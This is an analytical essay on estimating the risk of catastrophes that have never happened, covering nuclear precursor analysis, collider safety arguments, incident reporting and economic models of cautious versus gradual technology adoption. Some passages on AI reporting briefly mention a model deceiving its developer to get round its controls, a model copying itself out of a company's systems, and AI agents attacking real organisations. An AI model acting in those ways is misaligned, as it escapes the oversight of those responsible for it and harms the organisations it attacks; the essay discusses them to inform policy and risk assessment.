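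Adding the upper limits for separate dangers can also overstate the limit for the whole set, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns. Suppose a developer worries about ten dangers and has seen none of them in 300 releases. The rule gives a limit of 1 percent for each danger, which add up to 10 percent. But the same 300 releases were free of all ten, so the limit for the whole set is still 1 percent.

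AI releases don't fit the rule well. A surgeon repeats roughly the same operation, but developers release a new model largely because it can do things the last one couldn't. Ten releases without harm are evidence about the eleventh only to the extent that it resembles them.

A developer could count conversations instead of releases and claim billions of trials without a catastrophe. That record is good evidence about harms that an ordinary user might cause by accident. But for a deliberate attack, the only relevant trials are serious attempts by people who could use the model's help, and there may have been almost none.

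### Do survivors underestimate the danger?

If a catastrophe kills everyone, nobody remains to record it, so no historical record contains one. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued that people who estimate risks from history therefore tend to underestimate the worst ones.

In one example, a huge volcanic eruption has a 50 percent chance of happening in a given period, and humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving it. Among many planets facing these odds, half would have no eruption, 5 percent would have one and survive, and 45 percent would have one and not survive. Only about 9 percent of the planets with survivors (0.05 divided by 0.55) would have an eruption in their past. Survivors who took 9 percent as the risk would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

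Thomas (2024) replies in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that survival is itself evidence. If the chance of an eruption were 50 percent in every period, a planet would last ten periods only about one time in 400. If the chance were 1 percent, it would last ten periods about 91 percent of the time. People whose planet has lasted that long therefore have strong grounds for thinking that eruptions are rare.

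Thomas argues that the two effects cancel out. Let P be the chance of an eruption in each period and Q the chance of surviving one. The probability of a history with k eruptions in n periods, none of them fatal, is proportional to

P^k × (1 − P)^(n−k) × Q^k

The last factor doesn't depend on P, so it doesn't affect estimates of P. The rest is the usual expression for k heads in n coin tosses. Survivors can therefore estimate the risk from the eruptions they find, much as they would estimate a coin's bias from its tosses.

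Thomas has the stronger argument if people may treat their own survival as something that could have turned out otherwise, which some philosophers dispute. The dispute matters little for most of the harms that worry governments, because events such as an engineered epidemic or a month without electricity would leave many survivors to remember them. The only problem with a clean record of a few dozen AI releases is that it is short.

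### Calculating an accident from its parts

Nuclear engineers also had too few accidents to estimate the risk of a disaster from past cases. Commercial reactors had run for about fifteen years without a major accident, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), an anonymous review of Thomas Wellock's history of nuclear risk. The US Atomic Energy Commission asked Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at MIT, to calculate the chance of a disaster from the failure rates of pumps, valves and switches, which failed often enough to have a record. This method is called probabilistic risk assessment.

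Analysts often estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened by drawing a fault tree, which starts with the disaster and works backwards through everything that could cause it. They multiply the chances where several things must all go wrong, and roughly add them where any one would be enough. Suppose a reactor loses its main cooling once in ten years, and the core melts only if two backup pumps both fail and the operators can't restore cooling some other way. If each pump fails one time in 100 and the operators fail one time in ten, the yearly chance of a melt is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1, or one in a million.

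The calculation assumes that the two pumps fail independently. If one pump failure in ten comes from a mistake that disables both, the chance of losing both rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 900, and the yearly risk rises roughly elevenfold. One such mistake happened in March 1975, when electricians at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the room where the control cables of two reactors came together.

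According to Astral Codex Ten, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission told Congress in January 1974 that the odds of a significant meltdown were less than one in a million. The Reactor Safety Study, finished in 1975, put the chance of a core melt, including melts that would release little radiation, at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. A reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted in 1979, when American commercial reactors had run for a combined 400 to 500 years. By the study's figure, the chance of a melt by then was about 2 percent. One accident can't show whether the figure was too low or the industry was unlucky. A review group had already concluded in 1978 that the study greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates.

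Rasmussen's team did better at identifying the kind of accident to expect. The team found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than a sudden break in the largest pipe, which designers had concentrated on. At Three Mile Island a relief valve stuck open, and operators who misread their instruments cut back the emergency cooling water. Somebody had also left valves closed on both lines of the backup feedwater system, so the same kind of mistake disabled both.

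A fault tree can't include a cause that nobody thought of. The Fukushima accident of 2011 began with an earthquake larger than experts had thought possible on that fault. The earthquake cut the plant's outside power, and the tsunami that followed disabled nearly all of its backup generators at once. Deliberate attacks are even harder to analyze. Ordinary failure rates no longer apply, because an attacker would look for a time when one pump is out of service to disable the other.

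### How a regulator gives a near miss a number

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators shut off emergency cooling water too early. Operators at Three Mile Island made the same mistake eighteen months later. Davis-Besse was running at only 9 percent power, and the staff found the open valve in time. An engineer at the company that built both reactors warned colleagues that it could happen again, but the warning did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island.

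The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over reactor safety in 1975, now studies such events systematically. Its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes the process. Reviewers read 100 to 200 event reports a year and screen out about 85 percent. For the rest, analysts adjust a computer model of the plant, which works like a very large set of fault trees, to match what happened. They give anything that failed a failure probability of 1. The remaining defences keep their ordinary failure probabilities, even if they worked during the event.

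Suppose the imaginary reactor above loses main cooling and one backup pump fails to start, but the other works. The chance that an event like this would end in core damage is 1 × 1 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. If the staff instead discover that a pump has been broken for three months while nothing else went wrong, analysts calculate how much this raised the chance of core damage in those months, which here is from 1 in 4 million to about 1 in 40,000.

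The NRC generally calls an event a precursor if the estimated chance of core damage is at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000. One night in June 1985, Davis-Besse lost all its feedwater and a relief valve again stuck open. Two operators had to run to locked rooms in the basement to restart the pumps. Analysts put the chance of core damage at 1 in 100. The same plant's 2002 estimate was 6 in 1,000, for a badly corroded reactor lid and other faults that inspectors found before they caused an accident.

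The NRC lists seven significant precursors to core damage from June 1985 to 2002, and their probabilities of leading to core damage add up to about 3 percent. It lists none from then to July 2024. The absence of core melts is much less informative on its own and does not show what to repair. American reactors have run for roughly 4,000 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another core melt, which by the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about 1 in 1,300 per reactor per year.

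Most precursors to nuclear accidents are minor. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission once counted 138 in ten years, and its examples from 2024 include an oil leak from a failed gasket on an emergency generator at the FitzPatrick plant in New York. The agency still tracks them and released its annual report for 2025 in June 2026.

The analysts can assign these numbers only because they have a model of the steps that remained between the event and a disaster. Most of their models still leave out fires and floods inside the plant, so they have to estimate those risks more roughly. They do not evaluate security incidents at all, so the best-developed programme of precursor analysis does not cover deliberate attacks, which are much of the worry in biology and cyber security.

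### Learning from one case or none

Many organisations lack a model of that kind. *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991), by James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz, considers what they can do instead. An organisation can study a single event in more detail and collect interpretations from people who saw it differently. It can also treat near misses and imagined events as further cases. The paper warns that colleagues may come to agree on a wrong interpretation.

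Near misses are especially easy to misread. When two aircraft narrowly avoid a collision, one can conclude that the sky is dangerous or that pilots and controllers are good at avoiding collisions. Counting near misses doesn't settle the matter without a rough idea of how many occur for each collision. If there is one collision for every 100 near misses, fifty near misses a year imply a collision every two years on average, but if there is one for every 10,000, they imply a collision every two centuries.

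People often find near misses reassuring. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people to judge the manager of a fictional space mission. The manager made the same decisions in each version, but the mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one. In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through bad weather. Those who knew that earlier rovers had come through similar weather were more willing to drive, although the good outcomes had depended on luck.

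Insulating foam had broken off the space shuttle's fuel tank on many flights without causing a disaster, and NASA managers came to treat it as a maintenance problem. In 2003 a piece of foam fatally damaged the shuttle Columbia.

In later work with Matthew Cronin, Dillon and Tinsley found that people became more cautious when a near miss was described as a disaster that almost happened, and less cautious when it was described only as one that didn't. Readers are likely to respond differently if an investigator writes "one more password would have exposed every customer" rather than "no customer data was lost," even though both may describe the same event.

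### When theory is all there is

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse, and that the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. No explosion had produced the relevant temperatures, so the physicists had to rely on calculation. Hans Bethe soon concluded that the reaction would die out, because hot gas would lose energy by radiation faster than fusion could supply it. The first test, Trinity, went ahead in July 1945.

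Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946), a year after the test. They chose assumptions that would exaggerate the danger, and still found that the energy losses exceeded the gains. But they recommended further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

Physicists at Los Alamos were right that the first atomic bomb test would not ignite the atmosphere. Nine years later, designers at the same laboratory badly underestimated the yield of the Castle Bravo bomb, although they were able physicists who knew the stakes were high. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains that their model left out the breakup of one form of lithium, a reaction that supplied most of the energy.

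Ord and colleagues draw a general conclusion from such errors. When experts calculate the chance of a disaster, they give the chance on the assumption that their argument is sound. The full probability is

P(harm) = P(harm | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | argument flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it does. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in a million, which is a thousand times the report's figure. Making the original calculation more precise would hardly change the total risk.

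A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers would be retracted if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Longer arguments have more steps that could contain an error. If an argument has thirty steps and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3 percent.

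The table applies the formula to the one-in-a-billion report and to some variations. All the inputs are illustrative.

| Case | Calculated risk | Chance the argument is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One argument | 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| Two independent arguments | 1 in a billion | 1 in a million that both are | 1 in 1,000 | about 2 in a billion |
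| Two arguments with a shared assumption that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong | 1 in a billion | about 1 in 10,000 that both are | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 10 million |
| Tests suggesting that an AI model is safe | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 100 | about 1 in 2,000 |

A second argument helps a great deal, but only if it does not rely on the same assumptions as the first.

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York began smashing particles together at very high energies in 2000, some people feared that it might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists reviewing the collider's safety replied that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the history of the universe without destroying the Moon or the stars. One analysis used this evidence to put the risk below 2 in a billion per year.

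The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) had been running for about five years when Tegmark and Bostrom, in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, pointed out that its safety argument ignored the anthropic shadow. Their correction, based on when the Earth formed, put the risk below one in a trillion per year. *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* then claimed that the correction contained a fundamental error, and that an earlier result they relied on supported a factor of only one tenth, not the one thousandth they had used. If Thomas is right about the shadow, ignoring it may have mattered less than Tegmark and Bostrom thought. But the dispute is good evidence that experts can miss disputable steps in a safety argument for years.

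Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Giddings and Mangano (2008) gave three arguments against this. Several physical theories imply that such a black hole would evaporate at once. If it did not, it would probably keep an electric charge, and charged black holes made by cosmic rays would already have been trapped in the Earth without harming it. If it were both stable and neutral, it would either grow too slowly to matter or already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. They gave no probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano mentioned a figure below 10^−40 in a talk, and objects that the chance of a mistake in the estimate is far larger than the estimate itself.

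Ord and colleagues praised the report's use of several arguments but did not think it should settle the question. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, and the safety case had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, then the chance of the experiment destroying the Earth if the case was flawed would have to be below 0.15 percent. They thought it overconfident to assume this without an argument.

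That last number is the weakest part of their method, because the overall answer depends directly on it and nobody knows how to measure it. A physicist could reply that a flaw in the safety proof does not make it at all likely that the Earth will be destroyed, and choose one in a billion instead of one in 1,000. That reply is reasonable for colliders, since nobody has observed anything like the feared disaster. It is much weaker for a contagious pathogen, because epidemics are known to happen, and the remaining risk may be considerable if the argument that a laboratory will contain the pathogen is wrong.

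Critics also complain that such reasoning could forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues answer that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel. This partly answers Wildavsky's worry about an unlimited supply of imaginary evils, because a danger needs a plausible mechanism before anybody has to weigh it.

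### Who hears about AI near misses?

In December 1974 an airliner crashed into a hill in Virginia while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier the crew of another airline had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same hill. That airline warned its own pilots, but nobody warned pilots at other airlines. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential scheme that collects reports from pilots and controllers, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly.

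AI had nothing comparable in 2024. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) noted that the AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports, but only of tangible harms from AI systems already in use. The paper proposed that developers also report near misses and dangerous capabilities to governments, independent experts and each other. Developers would receive reports only if they contributed their own, to prevent them from learning from competitors' mistakes while hiding theirs.

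Legislators have since made some reporting compulsory, but mostly for harm that has already occurred. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, which it defines by their results, such as deaths, serious damage to property, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most of the categories of critical safety incident require injury, death or a catastrophe that has already begun.

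In one important exception, the California law requires a developer to report a model that deceives it to get round its controls. The duty applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This is a legal duty to report a kind of precursor, but a narrow one, because an agent can break into a stranger's network without deceiving its developer. Nobody was hurt when AI agents attacked real organisations in the summer of 2026, and the public learned the details mainly because the organisations involved published them.

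In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) reports that some databases also cover near misses. He argues that developers' safety policies still concentrate on prevention and include too little on how institutions should coordinate their response when prevention fails. In nuclear safety, an international scale lets people in different countries describe an accident in the same terms. AI incidents are harder to classify, and one of Mengesha's examples is a model that copies itself out of a company's systems but cannot improve itself. He proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud companies and governments would state in advance what they would do in such situations.

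A registry would help people respond to an incident, but not work out how close it came to disaster. The NRC calculates this for a broken pump, but nobody can yet do so for the Hugging Face attack. An analyst would need to know how likely the agents were to pursue a more harmful aim, how likely other defences were to stop them, and whether one fault would disable several defences together. More reports would help answer the two questions about defences, provided that investigators also record how often nothing went wrong. But the likelihood of agents pursuing a more harmful aim may depend on how models change from one generation to the next.

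### Which harms have a good substitute for experience?

People can learn something about a disaster without suffering it, so the third step of the objection is too strong as a general claim. How much they can learn depends on the harm.

| Harm | Best substitutes for experience | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Long attack on power, hospitals and payments | Fault trees, smaller outages, exercises | Which targets an attacker would combine, and how well they could obstruct repairs |
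| Release of a new contagious pathogen | Natural epidemics, models of spread, tests of defences | How that particular agent would spread and how ill it would make people |
| Mirror bacteria | Theory, experiments with mirror molecules | Whether the whole organism could grow in nature |
| Loss of control over AI | Incidents and tests with weaker systems | Whether a system that could win would behave differently |

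In the infrastructure case, engineers can observe most of the relevant failures separately. With mirror bacteria and loss of control, a large part of the risk depends on one step that nobody can safely try. If four steps in a chain have well-measured probabilities but the fifth could be anywhere from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000, the estimate for the whole chain is still uncertain by a factor of a hundred.

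## When is it better to wait, and when to go ahead and learn?

Governments have to make decisions about a dangerous technology even when the chance of disaster could be anywhere from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000. They can allow the technology, forbid it, run a small trial, or wait and study it. Economists have studied this kind of choice since the 1970s. One of their first results was that waiting can be valuable even to a decision maker who cares only about average outcomes.

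### The value of keeping a choice open

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached that result separately. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in an OECD manual on cost-benefit analysis, explains it with a forest that a government can keep or clear for farming. Nobody knows yet how valuable the forest is. Keeping it permanently is worth 320 if it turns out to be valuable and 60 if it does not. Keeping it for one period and then clearing it is worth 140.

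Suppose the two possibilities are equally likely and clearing the forest at once is worth 200. A government that had to make a permanent decision today would clear it, because keeping it is worth only 190 on average. A government that can wait will keep the forest for one period and find out its value. It then has an equal chance of getting 320 or 140, which averages 230, so it should wait.

Arrow and Fisher called the gain from learning quasi-option value. In the example it is 40, the difference between 230 and 190. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, explain that it corrects a mistake analysts make when they replace an uncertain value with its average and forget that they can decide again later. They do not count it as an extra benefit of forests. If the knowledge would arrive whether or not anybody cleared the forest, ignoring it always biases the decision towards immediate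 clearing.

The argument for waiting holds only if all of its conditions are met. If the government could replant the same forest, it would lose little by clearing it first. According to the OECD chapter, delay gains nothing if nobody will ever find out what the forest is worth. Irreversibility alone does not rule out clearing the forest. If clearing it at once were worth 250, the government should do so.

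### One technology, four choices

A simple example shows how the same reasoning applies to a dangerous technology. The technology yields a benefit b in each of two periods. With probability p it is dangerous, in which case it causes harm D in the first period and the government withdraws it. The government can first try it at scale s, where s = 1 means releasing it everywhere. The trial is worth

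V = sb + (1 − p)b − pD·h(s)

The first term is the benefit during the trial. The second is the benefit of full use in the next period, which the government allows only if the technology proves safe. The last is the expected harm, where h(s) is the share of the full harm that a trial of size s would cause. If a trial with 1 percent of the users causes 1 percent of the harm, h(s) = s. If even the smallest trial can cause the full harm, h(s) = 1.

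Let b = 1, D = 1,000, p = 1 percent and s = 1 percent. The trial is worth 0.01 + 0.99 − 0.10 = 0.90 if the harm shrinks with scale, and 0.01 + 0.99 − 10 = −9.00 if it does not. Never releasing the technology is worth 0. Waiting one period is worth 0.99 if study alone reveals whether the technology is dangerous.

These sums rest on several simplifying assumptions. A trial of any size reveals the truth, and withdrawal stops all further harm. A benefit next period counts as much as one today, and a loss of 1,000 is a thousand times as bad as a loss of 1. The only loss from waiting and studying is the first period's benefit. The table keeps these assumptions and varies p.

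| Chance that the technology is dangerous | Release everywhere now | 1% trial, harm shrinks with scale | 1% trial, harm does not shrink | Wait one period and study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.90 | 1.01 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| 1 in 100 | −8.01 | 0.90 | −9.00 | 0.99 |
| 1 in 10 | −98.10 | −0.09 | −99.09 | 0.90 |

If the probability p of the worst case is 1 in 10,000, the government should release the technology everywhere, even though the worst case is a thousand times larger than one period's benefit. When p is below about 1 in 1,000, the expected harm is smaller than the benefit that waiting would lose. People who want to wait therefore need some reason to think that p is not tiny.

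If the harm does not shrink with the size of the trial, the small trial is worse than full release in every row, because it carries the whole risk and yields almost none of the benefit. Starting small is good advice only because a smaller trial usually limits the harm.

Most real harms lie between the two columns. At p = 1 percent, a trial that would cause a tenth of the full harm breaks even. On the figures for very uneven disease spread, a single introduction has a 16 percent chance of starting an epidemic. Using 0.16 for h(s) makes the trial worth −0.60. Even this overstates the trial's value, because an outbreak that died out by chance might be mistaken for proof of safety.

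Study is rarely perfect either. Suppose it detects a dangerous technology with probability r, and the government releases the technology everywhere in the second period if the study finds nothing. Waiting is then worth

(1 − pr)b − p(1 − r)D

With p at 1 percent, this is slightly below zero when r is 90 percent, 0.49 when r is 95 percent, and 0.89 when r is 99 percent. In this example, the government would do just as well to give up on the technology as to rely on a study that misses one danger in ten.

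### When future knowledge is a reason to use more now

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, found that expecting scientists to know more in ten years is not always a reason for society to be careful until then, though people often argue that it is. They studied a substance, such as carbon dioxide, whose damage depends on the total amount people have used. People use some in the first period, learn more about the damage, and then decide how much to use in the second.

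Better knowledge has two opposite effects on use in the first period. It lets people choose well later, so they expect to be better off and can afford to worry less now. But it also makes their future less predictable, because what they do next will depend on the news, and prudent people prepare for an unpredictable future by cutting back. The first effect depends on absolute risk aversion, A, which measures how much people dislike a gamble. The second depends on absolute prudence, P, which measures how strongly uncertainty about the future makes them save. If v is the utility they get from consumption,

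A = −v″/v′ and P = −v‴/v″

Gollier and colleagues showed that the prospect of better knowledge justifies using less now only if absolute prudence, P, is more than twice absolute risk aversion, A. For one standard family of utility functions, A is γ/x and P is (γ + 1)/x, where x is consumption and γ is relative risk aversion, so the condition becomes γ < 1. They report estimates of γ from 0.1 to 100, so the condition may not hold.

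In one of their simulations, with γ at 0.5, the best level of first-period use fell from 10 to 4 as the expected information improved, and to less than 2 if people could not remove the substance from the environment later. With γ at 2 and no such limit on removal, better information raised the best level of first-period use. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the case for keeping options open holds more widely than economists had recognised, but agrees that it fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods.

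The more relaxed conclusion depends on the model's assumption that people learn how bad the damage is before they suffer any of it, and can respond by using less. But the technology in the worked example does its harm in the first period, so only knowledge gained before release can help with the first disaster.

### Acemoglu and Lensman's case for going slowly

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply the same kind of reasoning to AI. They conclude that society should usually adopt a transformative technology gradually at first and speed up later. In their model, an economy has many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. A disaster may occur, and if it does, every sector using the new technology suffers damage and some of those sectors cannot switch back.

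Let μ be the probability that the technology has a disaster in store, and λ the rate at which the disaster would arrive if so. As long as nothing happens, people become more confident:

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

A sector should switch when its gain today exceeds the expected loss from being stuck:

αQₙ − Qₒ > μλη × [Qₒ/(ρ − gₒ) − (α − δ)Qₙ/(ρ − gₙ)]

Qₙ and Qₒ are the quality of the new and old technologies, and gₙ and gₒ are their growth rates. α is the sector's advantage in using the new technology, δ is its damage in a disaster, and ρ is the discount rate. On the right, μλ is the chance per year that the disaster arrives, and η is the chance that the sector cannot then switch back. The bracket contains the value of the old technology's lost output plus the net damage from continuing to use the new one.

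In a working paper, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) put numbers into the model. They start with a 20 percent chance that there will be a disaster, which would take twenty years to arrive on average. They also assume that half of the sectors using the technology could not switch back, and that the damage would be between one and five times a sector's output. By the first equation, the chance of a disaster falls from 20 percent to about 8 percent after twenty years without one, and to about 3 percent after forty. If the new technology grows at 2.6 percent a year and the old one at 2 percent, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one grows at 3.8 percent, it should take almost 60.

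It can make sense for society to take longer to adopt a better technology. The damage in the model is proportional to the technology's power, so a faster-growing technology also becomes dangerous faster. Most of its benefits also lie far in the future, so a short delay loses only a small share of them. The equations suggest that the first sectors should adopt the faster technology sooner, after about 9 years instead of 18, but that the most dangerous sectors should wait longer.

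Private firms would adopt a new technology too fast, because they bear only part of the damage it does to society unless taxes or liability make them pay for the rest. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest barring the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a set date and letting the others decide for themselves.

### Gans's case for learning from use

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about a technology's harms at the same speed whether no sector uses it or every sector does. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, objects that regulators often discover harms only when people use a product in the real world. He shows that making learning depend on use generally favours faster adoption.

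His model, as he set it out in a draft, Gans (2024), has two periods, like the worked example. People adopt AI at a scale x₁ in the first period. Each unit of use brings a benefit b and, if AI is harmful, damage d. Harmful AI gives a warning with probability x₁, so wider use makes a warning more likely. If no warning comes, the probability that AI is harmful falls from μ to

μ(1 − x₁) / [μ(1 − x₁) + (1 − μ)]

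Suppose that people can stop using AI after a warning. Adopting it everywhere in the first period is then worth b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b, where δ now stands for how much people value the second period compared with the first. This is positive if

μ < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

(The draft's formal proposition has a minus sign in the denominator, but the payoff implies a plus.) The threshold is higher than b/d, where the expected damage equals the benefit of a single period. Between the two, the expected damage from adoption initially exceeds the benefit, but adoption is still worthwhile because it helps us find out whether AI is safe.

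Gans finds that if people cannot stop using AI, the answer depends on how optimistic they are. Optimists, who would adopt AI anyway, should hold back somewhat in case a warning comes. Mild pessimists should adopt a little more than they otherwise would, in order to learn.

If the numbers from the worked example (b = 1, d = 1,000 and no discounting) are used in Gans's model, learning from use justifies adopting a technology that is otherwise a bad bet only when the chance of harm is between about 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 500. At 1 in 100, adopting it everywhere is worth −8.01, the same value the table gives for releasing it everywhere. So under Gans's model, too, it is better not to release a technology when the possible harm is large enough and not very unlikely.

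His assumption about learning also makes small trials less valuable. If the danger were real, a trial at a scale of 1 percent would have a 1 percent chance of giving a warning. If no warning came, the probability of danger would fall only from 1 percent to 0.99 percent, which would not justify release. The trial would be worth −0.09 instead of 0.90, even though its harm shrinks with its scale. A first period without a warning would justify continuing only if use had reached about 90 percent.

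Gans was mainly discussing harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and threats to cyber security, which he regards as similar to those of earlier information technology. His argument is reasonable for them. Nobody could have learned from a laboratory test how generative AI would change the way students work over several years. The conclusions change when the first real case could be a catastrophe:

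| | Acemoglu and Lensman | Gans | If the first case could be a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the harm grows | With the number of sectors using the technology | In proportion to use | Even the smallest use may cause the full harm |
| How people learn | With time, whatever the level of use | From use, and more from wider use | The first clear warning from use may be the catastrophe |
| What bad news allows | Some sectors can switch back | People can stop, if adoption is reversible | Stopping prevents a second catastrophe but not the first |

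If even the smallest use of a technology may cause the full harm, the case for adopting it gradually fails, because using it in one small sector is as dangerous as using it across the whole economy. Acemoglu and Lensman's case for waiting can still hold, but only if people learn something while they wait. In their model, knowledge arrives automatically as time passes. In practice, somebody has to run and pay for experiments, and people would learn very little about a technology in ten years if nobody used or studied it.

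Economists had much the same dispute in the 1980s. Critics of Fisher and Hanemann pointed out that sometimes only development produces the information. Fisher and Hanemann accepted the logic but said it left two factual questions: whether people can learn only by going ahead, and how much they have to do to learn. An oil company has to drill a few wells off the coast of California to find out whether there is oil, but not to find out which species live there. The benefits of an activity often become clear only through use, while separate research can reveal much about its harms.

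AI companies can combine waiting with going ahead to learn. The laboratory trial of novices with AI models measured a dangerous kind of help, and it would have been just as informative if the models had never been public. But OpenAI had to let its own staff use its long-running model in a limited way to discover how it would behave.

### Does precaution forbid everything?

Governments often appeal to the precautionary principle when they restrict something before they have proof of harm. Gollier and colleagues quote a mild version from the 1992 Rio declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious and irreversible damage. Almost anyone can accept that, since few risks are certain. Stricter versions forbid an activity until its supporters have shown it is safe, which is close to the rule Wildavsky attacked.

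The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strict versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, including doing nothing. A ban on a new drug may leave patients to die of a disease it would have cured, and a ban on nuclear power may lead people to burn more coal. If any possible harm is enough to forbid an action, these bans are forbidden too. He thought people miss this because they focus on the risks that come most easily to mind.

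Sunstein kept a milder principle for losses that nobody can undo. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), it consists of giving up some benefit to leave things as they are while new information arrives, which is option value in legal language. In the worked example, at p = 1 in 10,000, waiting gives up an average of 0.90 compared with immediate release, in order to avoid a very small chance of losing 1,000. A government should wait in this case only if it thinks such a loss is more than ten times as bad as the figure of 1,000 implies. At p = 1 in 100, waiting is better even on average.

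Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, warns that the term is ambiguous, because time passes and any loss is therefore in a sense irreversible. This is true even of a lost afternoon, which nobody needs a principle to protect. The word can refer to the loss of future choices or to the loss of something unique, and anyone arguing for caution should make clear which they mean.

His objection holds against any rule that treats every conceivable harm alike, but not against a narrower rule. A government could restrict only those activities that have a believable mechanism for causing a harm too large for society to recover from. This rule would seldom forbid both an activity and its absence, but it might when, for example, research on a pathogen could either cause a pandemic or help to prevent one. The government would then have to compare the two risks. Suppose that doing without a technology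 left a 2 percent chance of some other disaster of size 1,000, and that releasing the technology removed that danger completely. Never releasing it would be worth −20, so releasing it at once would be the better choice, at −8.01.

The precautionary principle lets officials act before they have proof, which also leaves it open to misuse. Gollier and Treich, in *Precautionary principle*, see some support for precaution in economic theory but warn that people can use it for demagogy or protectionism. For example, a government that wants to keep out foreign food can always cite some scientific doubt about its safety.

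### Ruin and very large losses

Nassim Taleb, a writer on probability, and four co-authors argue in *The Precautionary Principle* (2014) that averages are the wrong guide when a society could lose everything. A gambler who repeatedly bets his whole fortune will eventually lose it, however good the odds on each bet, and then he cannot play again. They call such a loss ruin. If a society takes a risk of ruin p on each of n occasions, its chance of surviving them all is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 percent, its chance of surviving a hundred such risks is about 37 percent.

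They separated harms that stay local from those that spread through a whole system, and reserved strict precaution for the second group. This distinction resembles the one between h(s) = s and h(s) = 1. They thought that genetically modified crops belonged in the second group, but that small-scale nuclear power did not, because its accidents stay local.

Taleb and his co-authors do the arithmetic correctly, but they assume that the risk stays the same each time. If the first risk is 1 percent and learning halves it each time after that, the chance of surviving all of them, however many there are, is about 98 percent. A society could also reduce its total risk by accepting one danger now to escape a larger one that lasts for centuries. Taleb and his co-authors are right that one cannot judge a risk of ruin in isolation, as if society would never take another.

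Taleb and his co-authors' choice of genetically engineered crops as their example attracted more criticism. Plant breeders reply that conventional breeding also alters many genes, and a large review by the US National Academies in 2016 found no substantiated evidence that existing engineered crops were riskier to human health than conventional ones. A clean record proves little about rare disasters, as Taleb and his co-authors could answer, but anyone who says that a crop could ruin the world still has to explain how. Treating ruin as infinitely bad also creates a logical problem. Every option then has some tiny chance of an infinite loss, so they all look equally bad, and the principle again forbids everything. A society can avoid this by choosing the option with the lowest chance of ruin, but then it has to estimate the chances after all.

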